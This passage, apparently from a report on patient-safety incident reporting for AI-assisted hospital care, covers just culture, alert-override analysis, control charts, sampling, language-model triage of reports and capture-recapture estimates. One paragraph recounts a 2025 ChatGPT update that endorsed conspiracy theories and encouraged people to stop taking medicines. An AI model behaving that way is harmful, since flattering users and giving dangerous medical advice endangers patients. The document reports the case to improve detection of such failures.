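According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), accountable people need both the freedom to decide and a reason to fear punishment, whereas people in a moral crumple zone have only the second. The doctor was free to read the warning and examine the patient, but she should not have to answer for the threshold, the display or the staffing, because she could not change them.

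### Who draws the line

Just culture depends on a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and critics object that managers usually draw it. Dekker argues that an act is culpable only because people choose one description of it over others, and that terms such as "negligence" and "reasonable care" always need interpreting. He thinks who draws the line matters more than where they draw it. The managers who judge the doctor may have bought the sepsis model or ignored complaints about it, which would give them an interest in finding her at fault.

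Some evidence suggests that judgments of culpability depend on who makes them. In *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, Schuit and Scott (2021) interviewed and surveyed airline staff and found that pilots and managers saw decisions about culpability differently. Cromie found that maintenance staff at one aviation company reasoned in line with just culture, but their starting level of discipline varied with their site, region, role and experience. Managers were less punitive than operational staff, so giving the decision to colleagues would not necessarily make it more lenient.

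The facts reviewers collect can matter as much as who the reviewers are. In one of Cromie's scenarios, a junior technician uses an unapproved tool and causes $200,000 of damage. It then emerges that another unit had the only approved tool, that senior colleagues often used the unapproved one, and that the manager had demanded the job be finished before he returned.

Dekker recommends a safety department outside the line of management, a role for peers in decisions about a colleague, and clear information for staff about their rights and duties. The NHS tool partly meets these recommendations by requiring two teams, but neither has to include a peer of the person under review. For AI-assisted decisions, a hospital should also exclude anyone who bought, built or managed the system from the review. These measures reduce conflicts of interest, but someone still has to judge what the doctor knew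 when she closed the warning.

### Whether blame-free review lets everyone off

The opposite objection is that nobody may feel responsible if reviewers find eight causes and four contributors. Pont adds that neither managers nor employees find a blanket amnesty credible, and that people could break rules on purpose and then use a report to avoid punishment.

Dekker replies that blame and accountability are different. Punishment addresses what someone did, but a person can also be accountable by explaining what happened and taking responsibility for making changes. Blame may reduce this second kind of accountability because people who fear blame say less. He cites a 50 percent fall in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. Mui and colleagues likewise call their method "blame-free but not accountability-free", and warn that a review with no follow-up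 may describe a problem but not prevent the next one.

This reply is convincing when applied to the doctor, who gives her account and helps to test the repair. It is weaker when applied to an organisation that knew about the danger and did nothing. A patient's family may reasonably want someone to answer for that failure, in addition to wanting a promise that the threshold will be fixed.

Dekker told AHRQ PSNet that just culture is typically used to hold employees accountable, particularly in the United States. Its categories can apply to managers too. A ward manager who forgets to pass on a complaint has made an error. One who assumes that doctors always complain about new software has a risky habit and needs coaching. A manager who knows that doctors have stopped reading the warning, understands that a patient could die, and says nothing to avoid delaying the system's introduction is reckless.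 The override log does not cover these decisions, so the hospital should also record each complaint, who received it and what they did.

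## Sorting a large volume of events

A review team could spend days tracing one sepsis warning from the patient's data to the complaints the ward manager never passed on. A hospital can't do this for every override, so it has to sort events before anyone studies them closely.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a 2025 study of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, reports that the group's software generated 51,132,636 alert events in its hospitals between January and June 2023. Of these, 92.7 percent were passive notices or alerts that the software ran without displaying. The remaining 3,732,682 were interruptive alerts, of about 1,500 types. Reviewing each of these for one minute would take about 62,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 35 people.

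### Stable and emerging problems

Eleven of the 1,500 alert types produced nearly half of all overrides. One of them, a reminder to verify the list of medicines a patient was taking before admission, accounted for 299,523 overrides in six months, or 13 percent of the total. A team that wants fewer interruptions can therefore start by redesigning these eleven alerts.

A team looking for danger needs a list ranked by something other than volume. Four of the eight alerts that the Mayo team described in detail existed mainly to satisfy regulatory requirements, such as screening patients early for discharge planning, and overriding them probably harmed few patients. An alert that appears 40 times in six months would never come near the top of a ranking by volume, even if ignoring it could kill someone.

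The Mayo team screened its alerts in two ways. Alert-focused analysis ranks alert types by frequency and plots that frequency over time. The team looked for points where it began to rise or fall at least twofold. People- and systems-focused analysis first narrows the data by location, role and department, then ranks the remaining alerts. The team found the same trends with both methods. Alert-focused analysis takes fewer steps and requires no knowledge of the wards, but it doesn't show where the overrides happen or who makes them.

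Eight of the eleven alerts were "stable", holding steady over the six months, and accounted for about 40 percent of all overrides. The other three were "emerging" alerts that had risen sharply. The average override rate was 95.0 percent for stable alerts, 95.3 percent for emerging alerts, and 74.9 percent for the remaining alert types, so the rate alone would not have distinguished stable alerts from emerging ones.

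Stable problems were often easy to explain. The team showed the most overridden alerts to an existing panel of more than 30 clinicians, analysts and managers, who reviewed them in a single session. The panel noted, for example, that an old diagnosis of depression in the patient's records, rather than the reason for admission, could trigger an alert about suicidal thoughts.

One emerging alert that puzzled the panel told staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It became much more frequent in April 2023, mostly at one site, and accounted for almost 10 percent of overrides. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. Interviews with clinical and operational staff produced a better explanation. Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around that time. It had also redirected the alert, originally a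 tool for infection-control staff, to nurses and doctors. Nurses at the site, many of them new, thought the task was outside their job.

The team recommended sending the alert silently, and only to infection-control staff. The study gives no figures for overrides after such a change, so it is better evidence for the method of finding problems than for the remedy.

### Grouping events before reading them

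Software can count overrides by alert type, site, role and software version before anyone opens a patient's record. The resulting patterns suggest where to look first:

| Pattern in the counts | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Users override the alert at every site and in every role | The alert's rule or threshold |
| Overrides are concentrated at one site | Local patients, staffing or policy |
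| Overrides are concentrated in one role | Whether the alert reaches the right people |
| Overrides jump when a new version starts | The update |

These are only leads. The isolation alert would have matched the second row and probably the third, but the counts could not have shown that Mayo had changed its mask policy.

If a hospital splits the data too finely, most groups will be too small to interpret. Splitting 1,500 alert types by five sites, four roles and two software versions would create 60,000 possible groups. Mayo's 3.7 million interruptive alerts would average 62 per group, and many groups would have none. It is more practical to group by alert type first and then split only the types that are frequent, changing or potentially dangerous. Events that need urgent escalation should skip this step.

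Comparisons between hospitals are harder. The Mayo study notes that hospitals give different names to alerts for the same task, even when they use the same records software. A developer would have to match these names before it could tell whether its sepsis warning fails on surgical wards at every hospital.

### Control charts

An override rate varies from week to week even if nothing important has changed. A control chart helps to separate this variation from a real shift. The hospital plots the rate for each week between two limits that chance alone would seldom cross:

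p ± 3√(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the usual override rate, measured while the system was working normally, and n is the number of alerts in the week. The square root is the standard deviation of the weekly rate, which measures how much the rate would vary by chance if overrides were independent of each other.

Suppose users normally override 75 percent of sepsis warnings and see 400 warnings a week. Then p(1−p) is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives about 0.0217, and three times that is about 0.065, so the limits are about 68.5 and 81.5 percent. A week with 310 overrides (77.5 percent) is within the limits and needs no explanation. A week with 335 (83.8 percent) needs one because it is above the upper limit.

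The limits depend heavily on the number of alerts:

| Alerts in the week | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 54.5% | 95.5% |
| 400 | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| 40,000 | 74.35% | 75.65% |

With 40 alerts a week, the override rate could rise from 75 to 90 percent without crossing the limit. The hospital could combine several weeks of data, but it would then notice problems later. With 40,000 alerts a week, a shift of less than one percentage point would trigger an investigation. Such shifts will be common because overrides are not independent; one tired doctor, for example, may close ten warnings in a row. For very frequent alerts, the hospital should set wider limits based on how much the rate has varied from week to week.

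Chance alone would put a rate outside the limits about 0.27 percent of the time, so a hospital that kept a weekly chart for each of 1,500 alert types would get about four false alarms a week. Charts for all 60,000 groups would produce about 160.

A rate can also cross a limit even when doctors' behavior hasn't changed. Suppose doctors on medical wards override 60 percent of sepsis warnings and doctors on surgical wards override 96 percent. In a week with 300 medical and 100 surgical warnings, the combined rate is 69 percent. If the hospital then admits more surgical patients and each group gets 200 warnings, the combined rate rises to 78 percent. That is above the upper limit, which is about 76 percent for a usual rate of 69 percent, though neither group's rate has changed. Separate charts for the two kinds of ward would avoid this false alarm.

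A control chart detects changes, so it will not flag an alert that has been useless from the start. Mayo's eight stable alerts would probably have stayed within their limits. A chart of override rates could also have missed the emerging alerts if users had always overridden about 95 percent of them and only their number had risen. A hospital therefore needs to track both the number of alerts and the override rate, and to review the most overridden types even when nothing has changed.

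### Random review alongside targeted review

Once the counts show which group to examine, somebody has to read individual cases. In targeted review, the hospital chooses the cases most likely to reveal a problem, such as overrides of severe warnings, warnings that doctors closed within two seconds, or alerts with annoyed comments, which helped the Boston researchers find broken rules. Targeted review finds more faults per hour of reading, but it can't show how common harmful overrides are. If reviewers find 20 harmful overrides among the 100 most suspicious, that doesn't mean 20 percent of all overrides are harmful. Reviewers will also miss any kind of failure that nobody thought to look for.

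A random sample partly covers both gaps, but it is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose reviewers draw 300 overrides at random from 100,000 and find none harmful. If the true share of harmful overrides were q, the probability of this result would be (1−q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when q is about 1 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on the harmful share is therefore about 1 percent, or about 1,000 of the 100,000 overrides. Statisticians often approximate this bound as 3/n, here 3/300.

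If 200 of the 100,000 overrides were harmful, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 55 percent of the time. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1 percent, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 cases and find no harm in any. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful override. If they recognised only half, the upper bound from 300 cases with no harm found would be 2 percent.

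A simple random sample is also made up largely of the most common alerts. At Mayo, about 39 of 300 randomly chosen overrides would have concerned the unverified medication list, and nearly half would have come from the eleven most overridden alert types. Most of the other types would not have appeared. The hospital can instead draw a set number from each important group, then weight the results by group size to estimate the overall rate.

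A hospital could use both methods, perhaps giving most of its reviewers' time to targeted review and keeping a fixed share for random cases. It should report the results from each separately. The random sample should also include some accepted warnings and some cases with no warning.

### How large reporting systems read narratives

There are far fewer written reports than clicks, but each takes longer to read. NASA still has people read every report it receives. In April 2026, NASA wrote that its aviation system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In a September 2025 request to renew its reporting forms, it expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, or about 500 every working day. Airlines forward 85 percent of the aviation reports from their own reporting systems.

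NASA spends about $3 million a year processing these reports, or roughly $24 each. Labour accounts for $2.84 million of this, which would pay for about 19 people if each cost $150,000 a year. NASA says its analysts have more than 600 years of aviation experience between them, which makes up for some of the shortage of time.

NASA can read every report because it fully analyses only a small share of them. Hinson, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *Project AVIAN-S*, counted 6,428 public reports about events in 2019, when NASA received 107,879 reports. That is about 6 percent, but NASA merges reports of the same event, so it probably fully analysed a somewhat higher share of events.

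Health services receive many more reports. In 2025, hospitals and surgical centres in Pennsylvania sent 326,672 reports to the state's Patient Safety Authority (2026). In England, staff recorded 829,300 events in three months, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). Of the incidents with a harm grade, 94.2 percent caused no or low physical harm. Local and national reviewers can use these grades to look at the most serious events first.

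The national team reads only a small part of this intake. NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance*, written while hospitals were moving to the current recording system, puts the number at around 32,000 records a year, which would be about 1 percent of events at the 2026 rate. The team's main sources include events that staff recorded as causing death or severe harm. There were 7,737 of these in the first quarter of 2026, or about 31,000 a year, so they alone could take up nearly all of the team's reviewing capacity. Near misses like the tenth sepsis warning would then depend almost entirely on local review.

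This way of sorting suits a national body that has to deal with deaths first. A scheme for low-severity events would grade most of its reports as harmless this way, so it would have to sort them by plausible harm and recurrence instead.

### Language models that rank and classify reports

*Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could select which reports people should read first. The study used 101,239 reports from a Canadian hospital group. A committee had judged 1,037 of these, about 1 percent, severe.

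The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, in two ways. One version was a classifier that estimated how likely each report was to belong to the severe category. The other was a ranking model that learned to put more severe reports above less severe ones. Each version then ordered the fifth of the reports kept for testing, about 20,000, and the researchers compared the results with the severity ratings staff had given when they reported the events.

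| Method of ordering | Severe reports found in the top 200 | Share of the top 200 that were severe |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | 77% | 81% |
| Classifier | 63% | 65% |
| Reporters' own ratings | 21% | 24% |

With the ranking model, specialists could have found about three-quarters of the severe reports by reading 1 percent of all reports, but if they had stopped there, they would have missed about 48 of roughly 207. The reporters' ratings did much worse, which is a good reason not to sort by them alone.

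The figures may not reflect true severity, however. The committee had examined only 2,675 reports, and the researchers treated the other 98,564 as not severe because staff had not sent them to the committee. If staff had overlooked a severe event and the model ranked it highly, the test would have counted that ranking as an error. The model may also have learned to copy the staff's judgments, including their mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest having experts review a sample of the reports that never reached the committee.

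Only 56 of the 101,239 reports were labeled near misses, and the researchers' scale gave near misses a lower priority than events that had done slight harm. A model trained on such labels would probably put the rejected methotrexate recommendation far down the list, because the patient was not harmed. To find such events, a hospital would have to train and test the model on ratings of the harm that events could plausibly have caused.

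*Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study, tested a narrower task, deciding whether a report concerned a medication error. It compared OpenAI's o4-mini with two pharmacists on 200 reports. The model's classification differed from the pharmacists' on eight reports, an error rate of 4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7). Of these eight, only the model classified five as medication errors, and only the pharmacists classified the other three as such. In one case, either the model or the pharmacists had apparently mistaken the name of a sales catalogue for a drug.

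The model did worse at classifying the type of medication error, such as a mistake in prescribing, dispensing or giving the drug. Its label matched the pharmacists' on 153 of the 200 reports, an error rate of 23.5 percent. Hospitals need this more detailed label to choose a fix.

The model's instructions made a large difference. When the researchers gave it examples from the hospitals' existing classifications, which more than 500 people had assigned inconsistently, it matched human labels only about half the time. Their final instructions included the pharmacists' unwritten rules of thumb. A hospital would also have to agree on its own definitions before using a model to apply them.

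The researchers also ran the classification three times and had the model criticise its answer each time, which produced six answers per report. They suggest that a person review any report whose answers split 4–2 or 3–3. This is a sensible way to find ambiguous reports, but it can't catch mistakes the model makes consistently. If the model misreads a hospital's abbreviation the same way all six times, nobody will review the report.

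A classifier can be accurate on average and still miss rare events. Suppose one report in 1,000 describes a language model recommending a fatal dose. A random test set of 200 reports would contain no such case about 82 percent of the time. A classifier that missed every such case but made no other errors would still be 99.9 percent accurate on the full set. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a 2026 review of generative AI in hospital administration, makes the same point about AI-written notes. In one pilot, clinicians typically changed only 9 percent of the text, yet 5.3 percent of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. The review also mentions a test in which a language model classified 9,357 safety reports with high agreement, but that was not in live use either.

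Studies can also measure accuracy in different ways. Hinson and colleagues reported 89 to 97 percent accuracy for an earlier model that labelled the human factors in aviation reports, but they counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top nine. *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight* (2025) used neural networks that were not large language models to sort aviation reports into seven phases of flight. The networks chose the right phase just over 68 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing.

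Llama 3.1 8B and o4-mini are well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But a better model would not fix unreliable labels. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* had a language model recode American reports about medical devices, partly because earlier studies had found that the existing codes were often wrong. There are 487 possible codes for a device's fault, so some will have very few examples to test a model on.

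Automated sorting also raises confidentiality concerns. Chen and colleagues ran their models inside a secure system because they could not send the reports to an outside service. When NASA asked for public comments on its forms, some commenters recommended using AI to process or summarise reports, while another warned that automated processing would harm safety unless it could guarantee anonymity. A hospital should de-identify reports before a model processes them.

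For now, the safest use of these models is to set the order in which people read reports, with no report closed until a person has seen it. Where a hospital can't read them all, it should draw a random sample from those the model ranked low, though even that offers limited reassurance. In the Canadian test, about 20,000 reports fell below the top 200. If reviewers read 300 of them and found nothing severe, the 95 percent upper bound would still be about 200 severe reports among the rest, nearly as many as the committee had identified in the whole test set.

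## What reports miss and how good they are

A hospital's reports cover only events that somebody noticed and chose to describe. The number of reports depends on how many events happen, what share of them staff recognise, and what share of the recognised events they report.

Suppose a hospital's doctors wrongly dismiss 100 correct sepsis warnings in three months. Staff recognise 40 of these mistakes and report 10% of those, so the hospital receives four reports. It then promises not to discipline anyone who reports, and staff begin to report 30% of the mistakes they recognise. In the next three months, the hospital receives 12 reports, although doctors make as many mistakes as before. It would also have received 12 reports if staff had kept reporting 10% and a faulty update had tripled the number of mistakes. The hospital can't tell from the count alone whether its patients are in more danger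 or its staff trust it more.

In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.9 million reports that English hospitals had sent to a national database. The hospitals sent 66,931 reports from 2003 to 2005, and by 2013 they were sending about 1.09 million a year. The number rose because more hospitals and staff were using the system, not because care had become 16 times as dangerous.

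Regulators were using reporting rates to judge how safe each hospital was, but Howell and colleagues found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate in 2011 and its death rate or its patients' satisfaction. Rates were higher where staff said that the hospital encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told them what had changed as a result, and lower where staff said it punished people. These correlations were weak (the strongest was 0.26, where 1 would be perfect) and can't show causation, but they are a good reason not to rank hospitals by their reporting rates.

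A hospital that sees a rise in reports can have reviewers read the same number of randomly chosen records each month, a check that doesn't depend on staff's willingness to report. If the reviewers find no more missed sepsis than before, the rise more likely reflects greater trust than more errors. Low numbers call for the same caution, so the few safety reports that clinicians filed in Penda Health's study of its AI assistant are, by themselves, weak evidence of how often the assistant was wrong.

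### Comparing reports with patients' records

Researchers find out what reports miss by reading patients' records for signs of harm and then checking whether the hospital knew about it. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) studied 14 Dutch hospitals in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, and Pierdevara, Porcel-Gálvez and Eiras (2025) studied four Portuguese wards in *Adverse events identified by a trigger tool as indicators of patient safety*.

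| Study | What counted as capturing an event | Share of harm captured |
|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 2012 | An incident report | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | An incident report or any other surveillance | 35%; another 16% unclear |
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | An incident report by staff | 2% (10 of 498 events) |
| Pierdevara and colleagues | A voluntary report | About 9% (50 reports against 564 events) |

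The 2025 American figure includes harm that hospitals found without any report, so it is not comparable with the other American figure. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing records (54 percent) or through real-time monitoring of patients (40 percent). Staff may not have become more willing to report, although TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* presents the change between the two figures as an improvement.

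The 2025 study followed up harm to Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49 percent of the harm events, and the study asked them why. For 46 percent of the missed events, staff did not consider the event harmful, often because it was a known complication or side effect. For 20 percent, staff could not distinguish the harm from the patient's illness. For 16 percent, recording such events was not standard practice (Fierce Healthcare gives 18 percent). Hospitals admitted that they should have captured 8 percent, and 4 percent became known only after the patient had gone home.

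The hospitals that gave these reasons did not mention fear of punishment, but a hospital is unlikely to volunteer that its staff are afraid. A 2025 review, *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care*, identifies punitive workplaces as a major deterrent to reporting, along with workload and a lack of feedback. Both explanations are probably right, but they call for different remedies. A promise of no discipline won't produce a report from a doctor who doesn't think anything reportable happened. Few doctors would consider a correctly dismissed false warning an incident, so a hospital that wants reports of these has to ask for them specifically.

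Differences in definition also account for part of the gap in Portugal. Reviewers there counted 84 uses of restraints and 81 readmissions within 30 days as harm, together 29 percent of their total. Staff may have regarded many of these as ordinary care.

In the Dutch study, staff had filed 353 reports about patients whose records the researchers reviewed, but only 12 matched harm that the reviewers found. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues note that staff often report departures from procedure, which may harm nobody. Reports are therefore a poor way to count injuries, but they can include low-severity events that a search for injuries would miss.

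Hospitals miss harm unevenly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that 73 percent of the missed events in the 2025 study involved surgery or other procedures, and that teaching hospitals missed 62 percent of harm while others missed 46 percent. Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm, so they can't assume they will capture the worst events.

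Making reports compulsory doesn't solve the problem either. Hospitals had captured 94 events, and federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to outside authorities. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

### Errors that nobody recognises as AI errors

A doctor who reads a wrong score or a fluent but mistaken summary may have no sign of the error, whereas a nurse who finds a patient on the floor knows that the patient has fallen.

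ECRI surveyed 124 people in 2026, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34 percent said they had not, and 35 percent were unsure. If everyone who was unsure had encountered one, the share would be 66 percent. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

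The sample is small, and ECRI did not say in its announcement how it chose the respondents. The percentages count people rather than outputs, so someone who answered yes may have seen one error in ten outputs or one in ten thousand. The most telling result is that a third of the respondents, whose jobs mostly involve knowing about such problems, could not say whether they had seen one.

Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2025) has identified very few reports that describe AI as a cause or contributing factor. It warns that staff may not know that a program uses AI, and that its own analysts may overlook the connection if a report mentions neither AI nor the product's name. MedStar, an American hospital group, lets staff indicate on its report form that AI may have been involved. MedStar's own expert, Ratwani, calls this "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management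 Into Patient Safety Reporting*, which also notes that staff and patients may not know when AI is influencing care. A better form would ask which screen the user was looking at and let an investigator find out which model, if any, was behind it.

Users may also recognise that a tool is bad and not report it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* imagines emergency doctors who find software useless and ignore it. Nobody has been hurt and the software hasn't broken down, so neither the doctors nor the manufacturer has an obvious reason to file a report. Research has not supplied the missing information either. None of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of AI advice for family doctors and other primary-care clinicians, reported how often clinicians agreed with the advice or overrode it.

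Users are much better at exposing faults that are easy to see. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release, but users posted so many examples online that the company withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this worked because the fault affected almost everyone and made entertaining posts. A model that gave poor advice only to patients with a rare disease would not attract that attention.

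### Estimating what every method missed

A hospital can estimate how many events it has missed altogether by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose reviewers search a year of override logs and patients' records and find 60 harmful overrides. Staff report 25 over the same period, 15 of which the reviewers also found.

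| | Staff reported it | Staff did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log review found it | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Log review missed it | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 25 | Unknown | Unknown |

Staff reported 25 harmful overrides. The log review found 60, including 15 of the 25 that staff reported, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all harmful overrides, the total is 60 / 0.60 = 100. The two lists together contain 70 different events, so about 30 are on neither list.

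Counts this small leave the estimate uncertain. Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues (2026), in *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, give a widely used correction for small samples. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, giving 61 × 26 / 16 − 1, or about 98. The usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 73 to 123. In their simulations, a bootstrap produced more reliable intervals. This method repeatedly draws artificial samples based on the estimate and measures how much the result varies.

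A much larger error can arise if both methods tend to find the same conspicuous events. Suppose that there were really 200 harmful overrides. In 50 of them the patient visibly deteriorated within hours, and in the other 150 the harm was slow and easy to attribute to the illness:

| | Actual number | Log review found | Staff reported | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 25 | 15 |
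| Quiet | 150 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 25 | 15 |

The hospital would see the same three numbers as before and estimate 100 events, half the true total. The log review found 60 percent of the reported events only because staff had reported the easy ones, and it found 20 percent of the quiet events. If the same three numbers had come from a review that found only 5 percent of the quiet events, there would have been 600 quiet events, and the estimate would still have been 100. The confidence interval allows only for chance, not for this kind of error.

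Sangnawakij and colleagues consider this kind of overlap the most likely case in practice, so a hospital should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate can also be too high, because the lists will overlap too little if doctors don't bother to report events they know the log has recorded. Anonymous reports have the same effect when reviewers can't match them to the log. If reviewers had failed to match three of the 15 shared events, the estimate would have been 60 × 25 / 12 = 125.

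Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, applied the method to kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French hospital. They found 445 cases in the records and 36 in the national database of reported drug reactions, with 27 on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 593. By that estimate, staff had reported about 6 percent of the cases, although French law requires health professionals to report drug reactions. The record search was also incomplete, missing nine of the 36 reported cases.

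More than half of the reported injuries were of the most severe grade, compared with 18 percent of the unreported ones. If the record search also favoured severe cases, the true total was above 593. A third list would help test this, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists. For overrides, the third list could come from patients' complaints or a random sample of records.

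### What makes a report good

A hospital that receives only a few percent of events as reports needs those reports to be informative. Their quality has three parts, which a reviewer can score separately:

| Quality | What it means | A check on the tenth sepsis warning |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The report contains what a reviewer needs to understand the event | Does it say what the doctor saw, knew and did? |
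| Accuracy | Its facts and gradings agree with other evidence | Do the log and the patient's record confirm them? |
| Usefulness for correction | Somebody can identify from it a thing to change | Does it point to the threshold, the display or the staffing? |

A report can do well on one measure of quality and badly on another. The comment from Boston, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", was very incomplete, but it was accurate and exposed a fault in a drug list. A fully completed form may not reveal any problem that a reviewer could fix.

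Completeness is the easiest aspect of report quality to measure. In the English data, Howell and colleagues found a free-text description and a harm grade in 99 percent of reports, the patient's age in 63 percent, ethnicity in 36 percent and the reporter's type of job in 16 percent. A hospital whose reports omitted ethnicity this often could not use them to check whether a model fails more often for one ethnic group.

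A report field may be filled in and still lack the important facts. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* examined the 81 reports that staff at a Scottish teaching hospital had graded most serious out of 3,142 surgical incidents. Vital information was missing from 31 of them, and 12 described the incident poorly. Nineteen did not meet the hospital's own criteria for the top grade.

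*From model failure to system harm* proposes that reports about AI include most of what the sample log record for the sepsis warning contains, plus the output's uncertainty, the group of patients affected and, where possible, the number of times people used the system. Few doctors could supply half of this information from memory.

### Forms, narratives and follow-up calls

Ready-made choices can record only what a form's designer anticipated, and they are not necessarily more accurate than free text, as the misgraded Scottish reports show. Narratives leave out facts that the reporter takes for granted, but they can describe a fault nobody had thought of. The evidence favours using both, as the sample form does. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, suggests a report button inside the patient-record software that attaches a screenshot and other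 data. The physicians preferred telling colleagues and supervisors about software problems to using formal channels, so a quicker route might also bring in reports that hospitals now miss.

Long forms can also discourage reporting. ECRI attributes under-reporting partly to overly complex systems, according to TechTarget. A hospital that made every field compulsory would get more complete forms but probably fewer of them, and some answers would be as uninformative as the reasons doctors enter to get past an alert.

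No good study seems to have measured how much follow-up calls improve reports, although aviation has long relied on them. A hospital could measure this with little work by calling a random half of its reporters and comparing how many reports in each half lead to a correction. It should keep the calls short and neutral, because a reporter who feels interrogated may not report again.

### Anonymity and psychological safety

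Psychological safety is the belief that it is safe to take a risk in front of other people, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a senior colleague. *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems* (Jung and colleagues, 2023) reports that senior doctors in a radiotherapy department scored highest for psychological safety, at 5.68 on a seven-point scale, but filed the fewest reports. Radiation therapists scored lowest, at 3.56, and filed 1.35 reports each in a year. Physicists and the staff who plan radiation doses also had low scores, and filed 1.78 each.

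Interviews suggested one reason was that doctors could take a problem straight to the manager or the chief therapist, and some found the reporting system slow. Other staff felt unheard in person, and a written report meant a committee had to discuss their concern. One therapist said that typing a report, even with a name attached, felt safer than standing in front of a committee.

This is compatible with the English finding that hospitals which punish people receive fewer reports. Staff who dare not challenge a doctor face to face may still trust the reporting system, and they would probably stop using it if reports led to punishment. Another possible explanation for the radiotherapy result is that therapists and physicists see more errors because they handle the treatment directly. With a sepsis model, nurses may likewise report problems that doctors settle in conversation, so a hospital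 should also ask doctors and write down what they say.

Jung and colleagues had to leave out 74 of the department's 203 reports that year because they were anonymous and could not be linked to a profession. The most frightened staff may have written many of these, which limits what the study can show. The high share suggests that some people would not have reported without anonymity, but nobody can tell how many would have signed if they had no choice. A hospital can offer both signed and anonymous reporting and track the proportion of each. If anonymous reports become more common while the total stays level, staff may be losing confidence in the promise of confidentiality.

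### Rewards, quotas and trivial reports

Little direct evidence exists on what happens when organisations pay for reports or set quotas for them, so the case for or against has to rest mainly on reasoning. Suppose a hospital requires each of its 40 doctors to report two overrides a month. Before the quota, it received ten reports a month, and its reviewer had 20 hours to review them, or two hours each. She now has 80 reports and 15 minutes for each. Most of the new reports describe harmless pop-ups, because those are the easiest way to meet the quota. The hospital also can no longer use the number of reports to tell whether the model is failing, since it will receive about 80 either way.

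Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that very broad or vague legal duties to report AI incidents may discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the system with poor data. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave less serious harm to voluntary reporting. That division suits overrides, most of which the software already logs automatically.

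Trivial reports can still be useful together, like the reports of false sepsis warnings, so a hospital should thank staff for them and not ask anyone to judge in advance which reports matter. If one harmless alert produces hundreds of reports, the hospital can announce that it knows about the problem and stop asking for more.

Individual rewards also conflict with confidentiality, because a hospital can't pay a doctor for a report without telling someone in the payroll office who she is. It could instead reward the whole ward when a report leads to a correction, which would favour useful reports over numerous ones. Bonuses for having few incidents are worse than no reward, because the easiest way to earn one is to stop reporting.

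### Reports used against colleagues

A channel that protects the reporter can also help someone with a grudge. In the radiotherapy department, a physicist said staff sometimes joked that therapists used the system to vent when they were unhappy. The voluntary, non-punitive system at National Taiwan University Hospital received enough reports of quarrels between staff for researchers to study them in *Workplace interpersonal conflicts among the healthcare workers*. Such reports are not necessarily malicious, and they can describe a real danger to patients, such as a doctor shouting at a nurse for questioning an AI recommendation.

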